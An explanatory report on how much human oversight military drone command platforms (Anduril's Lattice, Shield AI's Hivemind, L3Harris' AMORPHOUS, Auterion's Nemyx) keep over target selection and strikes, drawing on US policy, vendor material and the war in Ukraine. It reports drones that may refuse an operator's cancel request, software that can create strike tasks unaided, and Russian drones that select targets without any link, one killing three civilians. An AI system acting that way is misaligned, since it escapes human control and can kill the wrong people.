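# Autonomy-forward and human-supervised command platforms for unmanned systems: how each level of oversight is justified

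## What are command platforms for unmanned systems, and what are the two oversight postures?

A command platform for unmanned systems is software that lets military operators task, coordinate and monitor drones, robotic ground vehicles and uncrewed vessels, singly or in groups. It turns a commander's order into instructions for the machines. If the order is to search a valley, for example, the platform divides the valley among the available aircraft, plans their routes, keeps them apart in the air, and combines what their cameras and radio receivers pick up into a single map. If some of the aircraft carry weapons, it also relays messages about their use, such as a proposed target for an operator to review or the operator's order to the aircraft.

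Human staffs did these jobs long before software could. The US Air Force doctrine manual *Targeting* describes how people in an air operations centre (the headquarters that runs an air campaign) combine sensor reports, match aircraft and weapons to targets, and send orders to crews. Software now does much of this work. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, a mission control platform, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

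An oversight posture is a settled choice about which steps the machine may take alone and which need a person to approve or watch them. In an autonomy-forward posture, the machine acts within its assigned mission by default, and a person steps in by exception. In a human-supervised posture, an operator approves each consequential step or watches it closely enough to stop it. Vendors use the phrase "under human supervision" more broadly than this. The two postures are the ends of a range, and the same product can often run at either end.

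### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a target, from selection to effect, and it is part of a longer chain of work. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. The six-word sequence is now formal doctrine.

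Dividing the chain into seven steps makes it easier to see where a person stands in it. Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Identifying means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, which the U.S. Air Force calls the "fix". Tracking means following it, and if the track is lost, the staff may have to identify it again or even find it again. Selecting means choosing it for attack. Approving means that someone with the authority decides the attack may go ahead. This involves checking the attack against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, and considering the likely harm to civilians. The last two steps are the strike and the assessment of its effects. According to doctrine, which combines selection and approval in its "target" step, that step can be the slowest part of the chain.

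Software can take over any of these steps without the others. A drone may fly itself, avoid obstacles and land without help, yet be unable to fire until a person authorizes it. Calling such a drone "autonomous" doesn't specify which steps it performs on its own. The US policy on autonomous weapons uses the ability to select and engage targets as its threshold, as Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explained in the 2022 CSIS commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Allen gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted hypersonic missiles to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics". That would make the missiles more autonomous, but the policy would not cover the change.

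### Two vocabularies for human control

Most public discussion describes human oversight in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can engage unless a person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, it engages with no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes these definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on what the organisation called killer robots.

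The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, uses different terms. First issued in 2012, it sorts weapons by who picks the target. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operator can halt an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

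People inside the military mix up the two vocabularies. In 2021 the colonel in charge of requirements for US counter-drone weapons told reporters that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS pointed out that it did not, and that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, but the match is inexact in several places. For example, the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons. Someone who hears "on the loop" may picture a weapon that is only partly autonomous, while US policy means one that selects its own targets and that an operator can stop.

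Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which tasks the loop includes. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, calculates its own course to its target aircraft. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) observes that the human is out of the loop if the loop means that calculation, but in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, which leaves the driver in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance. The directive is more definite about homing missiles. It counts one as semi-autonomous, even if nobody monitors its last few miles of flight, as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that its seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the operator chose.

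The loop terms also don't describe the quality of the human's involvement. C-RAM, a US Army gun system, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time to do it that some critics regard the human as out of the loop, according to DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is as fully in the loop as one who studies the picture for ten minutes. For this reason, DiNapoli would drop the loop terms and use "meaningful human control" as the standard. That phrase also needs defining, as does the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. The loop terms are usable if the speaker says which decision they refer to, and for weapons the natural choice is the decision to engage a given target.

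The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is a test case for both sets of terms. Its operators send it to a region, where it circles for up to nine hours and scans for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source and attacks without a person approving the individual target. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly calls it an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS, and it needs no machine learning to operate. Just Security dates this capability to the early 1990s and says the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

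Under the directive's glossary, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class or type of target does not qualify, and "enemy radars of these models" looks like a class. It is therefore hard to argue that people chose the target by choosing the region, the hour and the library of signals. It can be true both that a human ordered the attack and that the weapon selected the target. Weapons of this kind have existed for more than thirty years, but machines can now recognise a wider range of things. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in 2025, operates autonomously, and it reportedly uses AI to find and select targets that need not be emitting signals.

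Lawmakers may yet change what counts as an autonomous weapon. One U.S. Senate bill would apply the label "autonomous weapon system" to a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. Because of the "or", a drone that recognises tanks and then waits for permission to fire would be autonomous under the bill, though it is semi-autonomous under the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants the directive to cover mission planning as well, which suggests that planning software now falls largely outside it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way for AI to play a larger part in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou,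 2026). A command platform may influence an attack more by drawing up the list of targets than by steering the weapon.

### Capacity, setting and authority

What a system can do, what mode someone has set it to, and what orders allow it to do are separate matters. Arguments about particular weapons often fail because one side is talking about what the weapon can do and the other about what orders allow it to do.

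Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks through the company's command software. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which would put a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The opposite may have happened in Libya. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone says that an operator performs its precision strikes from start to finish. However, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Kargu-2s attacking convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted alone. The maker disputes this. The drone's specifications can't settle the dispute, which is about how the drones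 were set during those attacks.

The authority to engage a target comes from the chain of command. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives it to whichever command post has the best information about the situation and direct communication with the weapon's operators. A headquarters may delegate that authority to an aircrew, with criteria the crew must meet before it fires, or hold it at a very high level for sensitive targets. Two identical drones in the same mode can therefore fly under different permissions. The Department of Defense directive also requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, so a drone may well have a mode that its crew is not authorized to switch on.

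### One patrol under two postures

A hypothetical mission shows the difference. Six drones, two of them armed, patrol wooded hills where the enemy has been hiding mobile rocket launchers. One operator runs them from a command platform. Forty minutes into the mission, a drone's camera picks up a hot engine under the trees.

| Step | Human-supervised | Autonomy-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Order | PERSON: the commander sets the search area and time limit; the operator approves each route. | PERSON: the commander sets the search area, the time limit, a description of the launchers to attack, and zones where no drone may fire. Software plans the routes. |
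| Find | Software flags the hot engine. PERSON: the operator looks at the video and sends a second drone. | Software flags the hot engine and sends a second drone. |
| Identify | PERSON: the operator compares the two views and judges that the vehicle is a launcher. | Software compares the two views with its stored examples and classes the vehicle as a launcher. |
| Track | Software keeps the cameras on the vehicle. PERSON: the operator watches. | Software keeps the cameras on the vehicle and swaps drones as batteries run down. |
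| Select | PERSON: the operator marks this vehicle as the target and picks an armed drone. | Software marks the vehicle as the target and picks an armed drone. |
| Approve | PERSON: an officer with authority to engage checks the rules and the surroundings, and agrees. | Software alerts the operator and starts a 30-second countdown. PERSON, BY EXCEPTION: the operator can stop it. |
| Strike | PERSON: the operator orders the release. The drone steers itself to the vehicle. | The drone attacks when the countdown ends. PERSON, BY EXCEPTION: the operator can call it off until the final dive. |
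| Assess | PERSON: the operator studies the video and decides whether to strike again. | Software reports the damage. PERSON, BY EXCEPTION: the operator can order another look. |

In the human-supervised version a person acts at every stage, while the autonomy-forward version requires a person to act only once, before take-off, and gives them three later chances to intervene. If the operator is busy with another patrol during those 30 seconds, nobody acts after launch.

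Humans still exercise judgement in an autonomy-forward mission, but mostly beforehand. The commander has to decide what counts as a launcher and anticipate lookalikes, such as a logging truck carrying long pipes. In a human-supervised mission, the operator sees that truck on live video and can change course immediately.

Under the directive, the human-supervised patrol uses semi-autonomous weapons, and the autonomy-forward patrol uses operator-supervised autonomous weapons. If the second patrol's software waited for the operator's approval instead of counting down, that small change would put a human in the loop. Its weapons would then probably count as semi-autonomous, even though software had done everything from the search to the choice of drone. The directive lets machines find, identify and prioritise targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. The definition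 leaves open whether a person who accepts the only target on the screen has selected it.

The distinction can also blur when a mission starts out as semi-autonomous. Suppose a scout plane had already spotted this launcher and the commander had sent the six drones after it. The operator would then have selected an individual target before take-off, and the drones could carry out the attack alone as semi-autonomous weapons. But the launcher could move before they arrive. Just Security describes a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts had spotted from the air 20 minutes before. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would answer for an unlawful attack.

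### What each posture assumes

The choice of posture rests on assumptions about reliability, accountability and escalation. On reliability, the autonomy-forward posture assumes that the software will identify and select targets well enough, in the conditions it meets, for a person to stop checking each one. The human-supervised posture assumes that a person who checks will catch more mistakes than they add. Neither assumption can be taken for granted. In 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same location, and Ramos gave permission to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) nonetheless argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in close ground combat, while allowing that autonomous weapons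 may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Under the human-supervised posture, every engagement should have a person who can say this and who had enough time and information to make a real decision. Under the autonomy-forward posture, the commander who set the mission's limits and the people who tested and approved the system can be held just as responsible as such a person.

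The autonomy-forward posture rests on the assumption that either machines acting within preset limits will not escalate a clash faster than commanders can contain it, or reacting too slowly is the greater danger. The human-supervised posture rests on the assumption that pausing for human approval leaves room for restraint and is worth the delay.

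## How do existing platforms divide the work between software and operator?

Several companies sell software for missions like the hypothetical patrol in the hills. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, makes Lattice. Shield AI, an American company whose first drones searched buildings ahead of special forces, makes Hivemind. L3Harris, a large American defence contractor, makes AMORPHOUS, and Auterion, a drone software company in Munich and Virginia, makes Nemyx.

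Anduril publishes the guides that outside programmers use to connect a drone to Lattice, so readers can trace an order from the operator's screen to the machine. Public information on the other three consists mostly of product sheets, press releases and interviews, so most of it is vendors' claims.

The brand of autonomy software is a poor guide to how closely people supervise it, because the products do different jobs and can be combined or swapped. Shield AI's *The defining capability of intelligent machines* divides autonomy into three layers: software in a command centre divides work among many machines, software on board each machine plans how to do its part, and a lower layer keeps the vehicle from crashing. Hivemind works mainly on board, and its Commander module connects to any command system, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise*. A crew could therefore fly drones on Shield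 AI's software and approve strikes on another company's screen. In February 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat jet, switched between Hivemind and Lattice in mid-flight and completed the same test points under both, according to the Lieber Institute's legal analysis *Compliance by Design I* (2026).

### What the operator asks for

The basic unit of work in Lattice is the task. In Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, a guide for developers, the operator picks a drone on the screen, chooses a type of task, fills in a form and presses "Execute Task". In the guide's example, a reconnaissance task, the form takes only an object to look at or a point on the map, so the drone's own software has to work out the route.

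Other tasks require more input from the operator. Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an earlier guide, lists 19 task types. Operators enter the waypoints for a transit task, and for an area search they specify an objective, the drones taking part, and the zones the drones must stay inside or avoid. A Lattice user can therefore direct one drone from point to point or give a group of drones a goal.

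The drone's software, which Anduril calls an agent, reports when it has received a task, acknowledged it, agreed to carry it out, started it, and finished or failed. It can also reject a task at the outset, for example if the task is beyond the drone's abilities. Anduril's *Tasks overview* includes humans in its definition of an agent, so the same kind of order could go to a drone or a soldier.

Hivemind takes broader orders. According to *Autonomy at the Speed of the Mission* (Schaefer, 2026), an operator sets an objective, constraints and the points at which the software must stop for approval, and the software turns these into plans and tasks. It may revise the plan in flight, but only within those limits. Schaefer, the Shield AI vice president in charge of the product, presents this as the model the company is working towards, so some of it may not be in service yet. *Shield AI's New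 AI Product for Unmanned Aircraft Flight* (Rose, 2023), a sponsored article, suggests how little attention the software may need. It describes a Shield AI technical director demonstrating three V-BAT reconnaissance drones to an audience that was having trouble hearing. The director gave the drones a new task as a team and stood up from the screen.

L3Harris leaves even more to the machines. In *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability*, Munoz quotes L3Harris executive Jon Rambeau on how the software should work. The whole swarm receives one command, and the drones communicate with one another to work out how to carry it out. If a drone drops out, the others detect the loss and fill the gap. The operator doesn't need to know which drone is doing what.

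With Nemyx, the operator mainly sets the target. In a December 2025 demonstration, people set the target while Nemyx handled the timing and divided the work among eight small attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft (Biggs, 2025, *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions*).

### Who approves a strike

Lattice has a form for strikes too, which in the earlier guide has fields for the target, which weapons to use and how many, the desired time of impact, the direction and angle of approach, and limits on the release altitude. An operator who enters a particular vehicle as the target has selected an individual target, as US policy requires for a semi-autonomous weapon.

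Anduril's published task model has no stage for a second person to approve a strike. It records who created each task and who last changed it, but the creator can be an operator or an "integration", meaning other software. If a customer allowed software to create strike tasks, a drone could receive one that no person had filled in. Anduril doesn't state in these guides whether Lattice blocks this, and a military customer could add its own approval steps.

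The Lieber Institute analysis is more reassuring. It describes the AI in both Lattice and Hivemind as able to propose lethal action but not authorise it. It calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", although the usual term would be "human-in-the-loop".

In May, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Pentagon had chosen Hivemind for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone for use in large numbers. The company says people "remain in control of strike decisions" while the software manages navigation, coordination and execution. It also describes Hivemind's aircraft as acting "independently, without human intervention". Both statements can be true if people decide what to attack and software does the rest, but the company doesn't specify whether one strike decision covers a single target or everything the swarm attacks. Schaefer's approval points leave the same question open, because the operator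 defines them and might define very few.

L3Harris' *AMORPHOUS* (2024), a military product sheet, lists swarm attacks among the software's uses and states that individual machines can make "real-time tactical decisions", but it does not specify who approves an attack.

Auterion gives the clearest account of a person choosing each target. Prus (2026) reported in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that one operator used Nemyx to send three armed drones against three separate targets at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026. According to iHLS, a defence technology site, the operator picked the targets on a screen and then handed the attack over to the drones. Auterion says the operator authorised the use of lethal force, while software handled navigation, spacing and the final approach.

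In two systems in Ukraine, a person chooses the target and software handles much of the attack. The Shrike, a small Ukrainian attack drone, can carry Auterion's Skynode computer. Its operator marks a target through the drone's camera, and the drone locks on and flies itself into it, Janes reports. Swarmer's software first went into combat in Ukraine in April 2024, according to the company. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has full information about the others and can make decisions without a leader, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports. A person still sets the target, and the drones then coordinate to decide which one attacks first, and when.

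These accounts describe what operators did, which is weaker evidence of human control than a software lock would be. None of them establishes that the drones would not have attacked if nobody had picked a target. Auterion's (2025) launch announcement for Nemyx advertised a swarm that could "strike multiple targets autonomously".

### Stopping a task and losing the link

An operator can ask Lattice to cancel a task. According to Anduril's *Operate on tasks*, Lattice cancels the task at once if it hasn't yet been sent to the drone. Otherwise, Lattice forwards the request to the drone's software, which decides whether to accept it. Anduril's technical reference, *Cancel task*, requires an explanation for any refusal. In Anduril's sample code, the drone refuses whenever the task is already active. That code is only a demonstration, and whoever connects a real drone to Lattice writes the rule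 for when it accepts or refuses. Anduril added the cancel request to its developer kit later, as announced in *Cancel tasks API*.

A drone can reasonably refuse a request to abandon its task, since two seconds from impact it may have no safe way to pull out. But when a weapon runs with a human on the loop, the operator's only remaining control after launch is the power to call it off, so the rule for refusing matters a great deal. Anduril's guides don't list any tasks that a drone must always abandon on request. Some drones may have another way to stop them, such as a separate radio link to the autopilot, which guides to Lattice wouldn't necessarily cover.

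Cancel requests reach the drone over the same connection as its tasks, so a broken connection blocks both. Lattice doesn't wait for a drone to confirm that a task has arrived, and Anduril warns developers that a drone may skip a task without any notice if its connection drops. Lattice can send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and a drone that misses one can treat the connection as lost and try to reconnect. On one type of connection, the heartbeat comes every 30 seconds by default, in which time a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres. Developers can shorten that interval to one second. On the other type, the heartbeat is off unless a developer turns it on.

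The people who build and set up a drone determine what it does while it is out of contact. Anduril's *Principles* tells developers to assume that the network will sometimes be unavailable, but it doesn't prescribe a common lost-link behaviour, such as flying home, circling or carrying on.

Shield AI gives more detail. If the operator's link fails, Schaefer writes, the aircraft follows contingency behaviours that people approved in advance and doesn't set itself a new objective. This leaves open whether an attack already under way would continue. Schaefer says only that the operator keeps the authority to intervene, and the company's main product page, Shield AI's *Hivemind*, doesn't explain how. According to the Lieber Institute, independent safety monitors automatically keep Hivemind's behaviour within preset limits during flight.

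Contingency plans depend on what their designers expected to happen. When Shield AI sent V-BATs to Ukraine in 2024, its engineers had set the drones to stop using GPS at 200 feet, where they expected the jamming to start. One drone lost GPS at about two feet and flew some 60 kilometres in the wrong direction, co-founder Ryan Tseng recalled in CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025).

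L3Harris promises that machines running AMORPHOUS can complete their task "in the most challenging of environments", which suggests that they carry on without their operator. The product sheet doesn't give a lost-link setting. According to iHLS, each drone using Nemyx runs its own copy of the swarm software and needs no continuous human input. A strike could therefore probably go ahead if the link failed after the operator picked the targets.

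The table compares the four products. The Lattice entries come mostly from developer guides, while the others come from vendors' claims and press reports of those claims.

| | Lattice | Hivemind | AMORPHOUS | Nemyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator specifies | A route, a single action or a goal, depending on the task | An objective, constraints and approval points | One command for the whole swarm | Targets |
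| Software decides | How to carry out the task; may refuse it | Plans, routes and coordination | Which machine does what | Which drone takes which target, timing and final approach |
| Needs approval | An operator starts a task by pressing "Execute Task", but software can also create tasks | "Strike decisions"; other points as the operator sets them | Not stated | Lethal effects, which the operator authorised in the Florida test |
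| Interruption | Cancel request, which the drone may refuse | Operator can intervene; method not stated | One user can hand control to another; no stop function stated | Not stated |
| Lost link | Drone tries to reconnect; its other behaviour depends on the drone | Behaviours approved in advance; no new objective | Completes its task; no setting stated | Not stated, though drones need no continuous input |
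| Systems per operator | A team; no figure | A swarm; no figure | Hundreds or thousands | Three in the Florida test |

The last row gives the numbers that vendors advertise or have demonstrated, and whether one person can oversee a thousand machines is another matter.

### The Altius

The same drone, such as Anduril's Altius, can operate at different points in this range without any change to its hardware. When Anduril introduced the armed versions in 2022, it called the drone autonomous and said that one operator could control several. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* reported that the company also said the Altius had already demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike". According to Just Security, the drone can run an entire mission by itself, so Anduril could market it with an operator on the loop while its chief executive, in 2023, described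 an operator in the loop.

Trae Stephens, an Anduril co-founder, gave a similar account early that year in an interview available in a repost by New York News Alert, *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023). He described an operator who watches a target through an air-launched drone and then turns the drone from a surveillance tool into a weapon. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions," he said.

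The published Lattice tasks suggest that little separates having a human in the loop from having one on the loop. Suppose an operator orders an area search, and an Altius finds a vehicle that its software classifies as a rocket launcher. If the operator then fills in the strike form and sends it, a human is in the loop. If software fills in and sends the form, and the operator can only ask to cancel, the human is on the loop, even though the drone and warhead are the same. Anduril's public guides don't make clear whether a customer can set up the second arrangement.

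The most recent evidence comes from a US Army test of the armed Altius-700M in Morocco in May 2026. Army programme staff launched the drones, then handed them over to soldiers for the terminal phase, the last part of the flight (Roaten, 2026, *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*). This is consistent with a person making the final decision, but it doesn't prove it. The soldiers may have chosen the targets themselves, approved the software's choice, or simply watched with a chance to abort.

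Armies also tend to be careful with a new weapon. These were only the fifth to ninth test launches, and the Army planned to keep ordinary soldiers, apart from the pilot, out of the first live firing from a Black Hawk helicopter. So the practice that Anduril's chief executive described in 2023 probably still holds in US Army testing. It is much less certain how a unit would set the drone in a war, when operators are scarce and the enemy is jamming their links.

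### What "human supervision" leaves out

All four companies advertise some form of human supervision. Anduril executives told reporters in 2023 that Lattice would let robots do more while a human still oversaw their missions, according to Defense One's *New Software Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones*. Shield AI presents its LUCAS project as a step towards teams of machines working "under the supervision of a single operator". Biggs reported that Auterion's demonstration in December 2025 also took place under human supervision.

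L3Harris uses the word "supervise" only in its brochure for civilian customers, L3Harris' *AMORPHOUS* (2024), where it promises an interface that lets people "supervise autonomous mission execution effectively". It leaves that sentence out of the military brochure, which has the same title and came out the same month. The omission may not mean much, because L3Harris does promise military customers that a single user can monitor missions and stay aware of the whole situation.

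The same phrase covers both an operator who picks three targets for three drones and an operator who watches a thousand machines assign tasks among themselves. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A buyer would learn more by asking what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. When the operator is busy or out of contact, a weapon that holds fire will miss its target, while one that fires can kill the wrong people.

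That default needs limits, because a weapon that waits for approval can still pick its own targets if the approval is broad enough. An operator might approve "any launcher in this valley for the next two hours" with a single click. The buyer needs to know how many targets one approval covers and when it expires. In Anduril's earlier guide, several routine tasks, such as loitering and mapping, have a field for an expiry time. The strike task has a desired time of impact but no expiry field.

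It also matters who can change the default. If the operator defines Hivemind's approval points, a commander who wants a person to approve every strike needs a way to stop the operator from removing that step. Auterion comes closest to describing a weapon that waits for a response, but none of the four vendors' statements above specifies what happens when nobody responds.

### Why the firms say they built them this way

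The firms' most common reason for automating is a shortage of people. Anduril's Chris Brose told Defense One that US drone units had "way too many people inside of way too many loops", and argued that this couldn't work against a rival with four times as many people, meaning China. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, wanted to put the training and tactics of human pilots into software. Rambeau of L3Harris went further in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Taking the Burden Off the Operator*, saying that commanding hundreds or thousands of machines in a contested environment "requires more than human oversight". After the Florida test, Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, called the "one-pilot, one-drone model" obsolete.

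Shield AI puts more weight on jamming. Its general counsel, a former Marine helicopter pilot, wrote in *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War* (Carlson, 2023) that the company's focus was on resilience and "not on automating lethality". Carlson noted that most drones at the time needed a constant data link, and that the company mainly wanted them to do reconnaissance without one. Three years later, the LUCAS announcement also promised to shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it.

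Carlson also argues that smarter weapons could make strikes more precise. A weapon could be ordered to hit a location only if it confirms that an enemy military vehicle is there, and otherwise to abort. In Carlson's view, rejecting such software to preserve human control would be like taking the laser guidance off a missile and making the pilot do all the aiming. This argument is persuasive when a person has ordered the strike and the software can only call it off. It is less persuasive for a weapon that starts a strike by itself, even though both would rely on the same ability to recognise a vehicle.

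The firms say less about why people should keep the final decision. Stephens linked precise drones to avoiding "unnecessary casualties". Christian Gutierrez, who runs Shield AI's Hivemind product, told Inside Unmanned Systems that much of the policy was still unsettled, including "when do we turn it off, what does safe mean".

A shortage of operators is a good reason to let software fly, search and coordinate. Auterion's software does all three in a test where a person still picks every target. The shortage would justify letting software approve strikes too only if targets appeared faster than the available operators could judge them. Jamming is a harder problem for human supervision, because a weapon that must wait for approval can't strike if the approval doesn't get through. The Shrike partly avoids this because its operator picks the target before the final dive, but the link still has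 to last until then.

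## Why do jamming, speed and numbers push forces towards more autonomy?

Commanders and manufacturers give three operational reasons for more autonomy. Jamming can cut the link that carries an operator's approval. Missiles or massed drones may arrive too fast for anyone to judge each one. No force has enough people to fly thousands of drones individually. All three problems are real, but they justify automating some steps of an engagement more than others.

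### When jamming cuts the link

A jammer drowns a drone's radio link in noise. If that works, the drone crashes, or flies home if it can, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains. Ukraine's 413th "Raid" Regiment reported in August 2026 that it had jammed 696 Russian drones in 19 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. Of these, 646 were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera.

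The share of drones that jamming stops is harder to establish. The regiment didn't say how many got through. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps puts its own success at "up to 95%" in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), a best case from the people doing the jamming. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives an older figure, apparently from late 2024, of 45% of Russian drones over two months. There seems to be no independent public estimate for 2026.

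Both armies have responded with drones that can finish an attack alone. In an interview summarised in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in the 413th Regiment and a former drone operator, says that many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock like the Shrike's, which keeps working if the video and control links fail. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, has a similar function, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

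The technology spread quickly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) still thought the battlefield AI revolution had not arrived. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for Ukraine's short-range drones and 2026 for its mid-range ones. One of the mid-range drones is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy. In September, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine had used that many in about three months. Nobody has published how many of them lost contact and still hit their targets.

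It is also unclear who picks the Hornet's targets. Zhluktenko says operators do. Rozouvan describes a tracking system that can detect and engage targets autonomously, and the manufacturer declined to discuss how the drone is piloted, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from about early 2025, has the best figures on what autonomy adds. It draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. With manual control, 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeeded. With autonomous navigation, 70 to 80 percent did, and units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates from people who use or sell the technology, and some of the strikes only had to land within a "reasonable radius",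 but even half that gain would be big. The gain came from software that flew the drone, while people still decided whether to engage.

### Choosing the target before launch

Target lock doesn't help a drone that loses contact before anyone has marked a target. One solution is to choose the target before launch.

In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and attacked the bombers parked there. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says its best drone operators ran the attack from a control point and destroyed 41 aircraft. In a statement quoted by Janes, the service said some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off on reaching a "specifically designated target". Janes thought operators probably steered other drones by hand at the end. Just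 Security says the drones could identify and prioritise targets themselves, though operators still selected the final target groups on their screens.

These accounts leave some doubt about how much the software did, but people had clearly decided what to attack. Parked bombers are close to an ideal case for approval before launch, because they are large and distinctive, stand on a military airfield, and little is likely to change between the approval and the strike. A strike on a mobile rocket launcher is much harder to approve in advance, because the launcher may have moved.

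Russia's V2U avoids this problem by letting software find the target. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate publicised the drone on 9 June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds the caveat "if these reports are true". Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, who posted that V2Us were already flying 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front by mid-May.

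Stronger evidence came later, from V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in 2025. Those from June and July carried modems, which suggests that they relied at least partly on an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, according to a CSIS study of Russian drones, which concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The technical findings come from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but it is hard to see how anyone could have steered a drone that had no receiver. Without a communications link, the drone has no control signal to jam, but nobody can call it off either.

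CSIS also describes a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and attacked. It treats this as a sign that the drones selected targets together. But the V2Us captured over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

A commander can confine this kind of weapon to a small area and a short period. That reduces the number of things it can hit by mistake but offers little protection to civilians inside the area. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays this from the New York Times. The drone chose its own target, according to Katola's *A Russian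 drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), and investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. A tight boundary would help more at sea or over an empty stretch of front than in a city.

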